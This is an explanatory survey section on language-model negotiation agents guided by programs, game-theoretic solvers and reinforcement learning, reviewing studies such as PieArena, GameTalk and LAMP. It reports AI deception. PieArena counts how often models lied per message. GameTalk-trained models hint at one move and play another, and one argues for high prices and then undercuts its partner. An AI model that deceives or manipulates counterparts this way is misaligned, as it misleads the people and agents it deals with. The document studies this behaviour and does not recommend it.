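A central planner is a much less reliable benchmark when the agents have different owners, because it depends on honest reports. In Mia and Leo's scenario, both get 9 points from three stone. If Mia claims she gets 12, a planner that uses her report and maximises the total will give her nine stone every round, leaving Leo with 2 points each time.

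## Putting a computed or learned strategy behind the words

When agents have different owners and can't share one planner, each can still choose its strategy with its own program and talk to the others through a language model, as Cicero did in Diplomacy. Similar systems exist for haggling, scheduling and debate, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model.

### A program sets the price and a model writes the sentence

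In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He He, Derek Chen and colleagues split a bargaining agent into three parts. A parser reduces each incoming message to a short code, such as "propose, price = 50". A manager picks the code for the reply, and a generator turns that code into a sentence. The manager can follow fixed rules, imitate people or learn by reinforcement learning. The manager never chooses words, so training it to get better prices doesn't make the agent's English worse, as it did in agents that learned strategy and wording together.

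*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar division to large language models acting as buyers. A simple program set each offer, and a language model put it into words. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and the buyers' profits rose about tenfold.

Suppose a seller lists a lamp at $120 but would accept $60, and the buyer would pay up to $100. The buyer's program opens at $50, adds $10 each round, and accepts any price no higher than its next offer. The narrator writes that the lamp is lovely but has a scratch, so $50 seems fair. The seller answers that it is nearly new and asks for $110. The parser keeps only the number, and the program moves to $60, which the narrator describes as a stretch for the buyer's budget. The seller comes down to $95. The program offers $70, and the seller asks for $80. The program's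 next offer would have been $80, so it accepts, and each side gains $20.

This design ensures that each player keeps to its part of the plan, which is one premise of the case against talk. A language model might start with a limit of $100 and then agree to $105 during the conversation, but the program can't. The plan still has to be good. If the program never offered more than $55, the buyer would go home without the lamp. The narrator can also cause problems between offers, by revealing the buyer's limit if it has access to it, or by promising to collect the lamp today, a commitment that the program doesn't track.

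A language model wrote the messages both with and without the program, so the jump in deal rates is evidence that the program improved the offers rather than the wording.

Newer models need less protection against bad prices. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models negotiated scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Nine of them accepted terms worse than their outside option in at most 1% of their deals, and the worst model did so in 5%. The models differed much more in arithmetic. In negotiations with several terms, GPT-5.2 calculated correctly every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 80% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 5.4% of the time. A few lines of code could do these sums without error, so there is still a case for leaving them to a program.

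### Solving a game whose moves are instructions

An offer in a price negotiation is a number, so a simple program can choose it. In a debate, an agent has to choose what kind of argument to make, and there are far too many possible sentences for a solver to choose among. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) makes the game smaller by having the solver choose instructions for a language model instead of sentences.

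1. The designer lists a few possible instructions. When trading fruit, the agent can write in a calm, assertive or submissive tone, or in any tone it likes. In a debate it can appeal to logic, character or emotion, and in scheduling it can propose a particular day.
2. A language model writes an opening message under each instruction, then a reply to each of those messages under each instruction, and so on up to a fixed length. The result is a tree of simulated conversations.
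3. A second language model reads each finished conversation and estimates what each player earned.
4. A solver uses these estimates to find an approximate equilibrium.
5. During a real conversation, the agent draws its next instruction from the solver's probabilities and adds it to the language model's prompt.

The solver can finish in a practical time only because the list of instructions is short. With four tones and two messages from each player, the tree has 4⁴ = 256 complete conversations, even if the model writes one version of each message. A third message from each player raises this to 4,096. The result is an equilibrium of the small game, and a real opponent may do something that isn't on the list. The method also needs both players' valuations to score the conversations, so it doesn't solve the problem of private information.

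Gemp and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on 200 generated games of each type.

| | Gain from adopting the solver's advice | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| **Scheduling a meeting** | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| **Trading fruit** | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The first column shows how much a player gains by switching to the solver's advice when neither side has been using it. The second shows how much a player could gain by departing from the advice when both sides follow it. A debate pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the gain of 0.106 amounts to about one extra win in every ten debates.

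These gains depend on the language model that estimated the payoffs. For scheduling and fruit trading, the researchers could check its estimates against conversations with known payoffs, and the average error was often below 10%. Debates have no correct payoff to check against, so the solver may partly have found the style of argument that the judge prefers. The model that wrote the messages also didn't always follow instructions. Another model recognised the intended style in 75 of 100 debate messages.

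The same language model wrote the messages with and without the solver, so the gains come from choosing better instructions. In fruit trading the instructions concerned only tone, but the gains there may not come from wording alone, because an agent told to be submissive may also propose different trades, as the friendly agents in the MIT competition probably did.

In a variant of the fruit-trading game, the method generated new tones, kept whichever did best against the current equilibrium, and solved the game again. The first solution favoured the submissive tone, and the search then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". Gemp and colleagues suggest that submissiveness might work by appealing to the other model's sense of responsibility or fairness. If so, the solution depends on how one model reacts to tone, and it could fail against a person or a different model.

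To avoid building a tree for every conversation, the researchers also trained a small neural network to predict the solver's advice. They then asked whether a player should send an agent guided by this network or an unguided one to negotiate. In equilibrium, players would choose the guided agent about 76% of the time for fruit trading but only 44% of the time for scheduling, so the network's advice is not always worth using. The network received a numerical summary of the conversation, which may have captured its tone better than the days under discussion.

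### Prompting the model to plan for itself

A designer can also leave out the solver and prompt the language model to do the strategic reasoning. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua and colleagues, 2024) guided models through such reasoning step by step, which helped them find near-optimal divisions in negotiations. Hua and colleagues also point out that deciding whether to use such a procedure is itself a game, because the procedure's value depends on what the other side does. For example, if an agent always works out a fair and efficient division from what both sides report, a partner who knows this can exaggerate its needs to get a larger share.

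Zhu and colleagues tested a newer version of this idea. Before each message, they prompted the model to record the offers so far and what the other side seemed to want, labeling its guesses. Another prompt had it set a goal for the round and draft an offer. The other side saw neither the notes nor the plan. The notes help with two problems that the case against talk assumes away, because they gather clues about private information and make it harder to forget what the agents have agreed. However, the model also writes the plan, so its ability limits how good the plan can be.

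In one scenario, copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with several terms, playing 20 games with the planning prompts and 20 without. The measure was joint efficiency, which counts only gains over the outside options. Zhu and colleagues averaged it over games with a verified deal, in which both agents reported the same terms. The last two columns of the table show the average over all games, with those lacking a verified deal counted as zero.

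| | Verified deals, no planning prompts | Verified deals, planning prompts | All games, no planning prompts | All games, planning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 96% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 80% | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| **Grok 3** | 85% | 96% | 81% | 72% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 75% | 86% | 75% | 52% |

For comparison, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87%. Judged by verified deals, the planning prompts significantly helped six of the 13 models and made little difference to the strongest ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had a verified deal in all 20 games without the prompts and in only 12 with them, and Grok 3 fell from 19 to 15. If games without a verified deal count as zero, planning made both models worse. Some of those games may have failed only because the agents wrote down the same agreement differently, which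 two people could have quickly sorted out. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on both measures.

The note-taking prompt alone significantly helped three of the 12 models in a separate comparison, and both prompts together helped six. The agents could exchange messages in every condition, so these results show the effect of planning but not of talking.

Unaided frontier models already bargain well against people. In a negotiation over the price of a small property, GPT-5 captured 60% of the gains against students who had just finished a negotiation course. The planning prompts did not significantly increase its share. In a job negotiation where GPT-5 always had the prompts, the students captured 54%, but the difference from an even split could easily be due to chance.

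Planning also changed how often some models lied, as judged by other language models. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 0.27 lies per message to 0.19, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.33 to 0.46. Lying brought only a small advantage. In deals with several terms, an agent that told one more lie per message than its partner got about 3 percentage points more of the gains.

### Training the talker

With reinforcement learning, a language model can improve its strategy and its messages together. Training requires only a score for each finished game, so nobody has to list the possible instructions or build a tree of conversations. As with any learned policy, though, the model's skill may not carry over to unfamiliar partners.

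Liao and colleagues, whose self-play training helped GPT-3.5 divide items with people, studied how the result depends on what the players want. They gave each player a reward of

own points + *λ* × partner's points

With *λ* = 0 the players are selfish, with *λ* = 1 they share the same goal, and with *λ* = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss.

| Average score with a copy of itself | GPT-3.5, untrained | GPT-3.5, trained | GPT-4, untrained | Highest possible average |
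|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish players** | 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| **Shared goal** | 0.7 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 15 |

The trained models achieved 77% of the possible score when selfish and 81% with a shared goal, so conflicting interests lowered scores surprisingly little. Using a better model could also have produced most of the improvement, since GPT-4, with no training on the game, closed about 70% of the gap between untrained and trained GPT-3.5. Human data also worked well. Selfish GPT-3.5 agents averaged 5.3 after training on 300 conversations between people, and two rounds of self-play then raised this to 6.2.

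When the players were strictly opposed, self-play taught the models to reach agreements with their own copies but did not improve their results against GPT-4. In this version of the game, any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other a negative one, and failing to agree gives both zero. Two players who knew each other's values would therefore agree only to a tie. The training may have made things worse. Few games had positive scores, so the researchers also kept games that ended in a zero-scoring agreement, which taught the models to make deals that gained them nothing.

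*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to win games by talking. Its opponent was a copy of the same model without this training. The software copied a conversation partway through, and the model wrote a different reply in each copy and then played each one to the end of the game. Two of the three training methods compared the final results and made the more successful replies more likely. The third trained the model on whole conversations that had ended well.

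The model also received a reward for influence. At a given point in the conversation, the software estimated the opponent's next move and calculated the best payoff the model could get against that move. This payoff rose if a message made the opponent easier to beat. A smaller reward encouraged natural-sounding messages.

| | Untrained | Best trained model | Silent equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|
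| **Rock, paper, scissors: wins** | 31% | 73% | 33% |
| **Price competition: share of monopoly profit** | −12% | 44% | about 0% |
| **Bargaining: share of the gains** | 38% | 82% | not tested |

In rock, paper, scissors, the trained models hinted at one move and then played another. An opponent that ignored the hints and chose each move at random a third of the time would have broken even on average against any agent. The models therefore gained their advantage because their opponents believed the hints.

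The silent player in the table is also a weak comparison. It follows the equilibrium without trying to exploit the opponent's habits, whereas a policy trained without messages might have learned to exploit them. Because the researchers knew a model could win without conversation, they banned it from playing paper in a preliminary test. If both players know about the ban, the best result a computed strategy can guarantee the restricted player is winning about 11% of games and losing about 44%. The model trained with the influence reward won 56% and lost 16%. This is better evidence that the messages helped, though a silent learner could still have exploited an opponent that played badly.

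The model became more persuasive without learning to understand its opponent. When Conchello Vendrell and colleagues rewarded it for predicting the opponent's moves instead, its predictions improved, but it won only 21% of the restricted games, compared with 42% when it was trained on the game's score alone.

In the price competition, two sellers set prices over several rounds, and the cheaper one takes the whole market. The most profitable model argued for high prices and then undercut its partner. It earned 44% of the monopoly profit, less than the 50% each seller would have earned if both had kept their prices high. Customers would probably prefer the deceptive seller, since it breaks up the cartel it proposes. An opponent that learned from experience would soon stop relying on what it said, but training against a fixed partner gives a model no incentive to avoid this. The agents trained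 with Advantage Alignment, by contrast, learned to cooperate with partners that did the same.

### Messages as inputs to a learned policy

In the systems described so far, the language model writes the agent's side of the conversation. In *Think, Speak, Decide*, Ma, Mi and colleagues (2025) present LAMP, in which the language model also interprets information for a learned policy. They tested it in TaxAI, a simulated economy where households decide how much to save and how long to work, and a government sets taxes. Consumption increases a household's reward and work reduces it.

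In LAMP, a language model turns the economy's statistics into a news report at intervals, or after a sudden change in inequality, welfare or output. It then writes private reasoning for each household about what the news means. At longer intervals, each household also broadcasts a statement, which the others use to guess how rich it is and how far to trust it. LAMP converts the private reasoning and each household's reflections on the others' statements into a short list of numbers. The learned policy uses these numbers and the household's ordinary data to choose the household's savings and working hours.

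No household sees another's wealth, so the messages could in principle help by conveying private information. The policy still has to learn how to use that information.

| | Average household reward |
|---|---|
| **LAMP** | **8.52** |
| **Fixed economic rule** | 7.60 |
| **Language model with step-by-step reasoning and actions (ReAct)** | 7.44 |
| **Random choices** | 6.53 |
| **Language model alone** | 6.35 |
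| **Learned policy alone (MADDPG)** | 5.21 |

Ma and colleagues report that LAMP improved on learning without language by 63.5% and on a language model alone by 34.0%. The first figure is misleading because the policy learned without language did worse than random choices, so it is a poor measure of what learning can achieve. When they used a different learning method, MAPPO, LAMP scored 8.67 and the version without language scored 8.61, a gain of less than 1%.

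The second figure compares LAMP with a language model that had no training in the simulated economy. LAMP's lead fell to 14.5% against the ReAct agent, which used the same language model more effectively. Part of that lead must come from training.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of LAMP one at a time, which separates the effect of talking from that of reasoning. Without the broadcast statements, the average reward fell from 8.52 to 8.42, a smaller change than the variation between runs. Without the long-term news and reasoning, it fell to 5.31. Households that couldn't talk worked 71% more and consumed 41% more, which Ma and colleagues consider a sign of inefficiency. But the reward already includes the benefit of consumption and the burden of work, so the shorter hours of households that could talk are not an additional gain.

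The households had little to negotiate, because each controlled only its own savings and working hours. The published examples of their statements are general appeals for fair wages and progressive taxes. One statement urges policymakers to raise the minimum wage, but the simulated government could not respond because its policy took only numbers as input.
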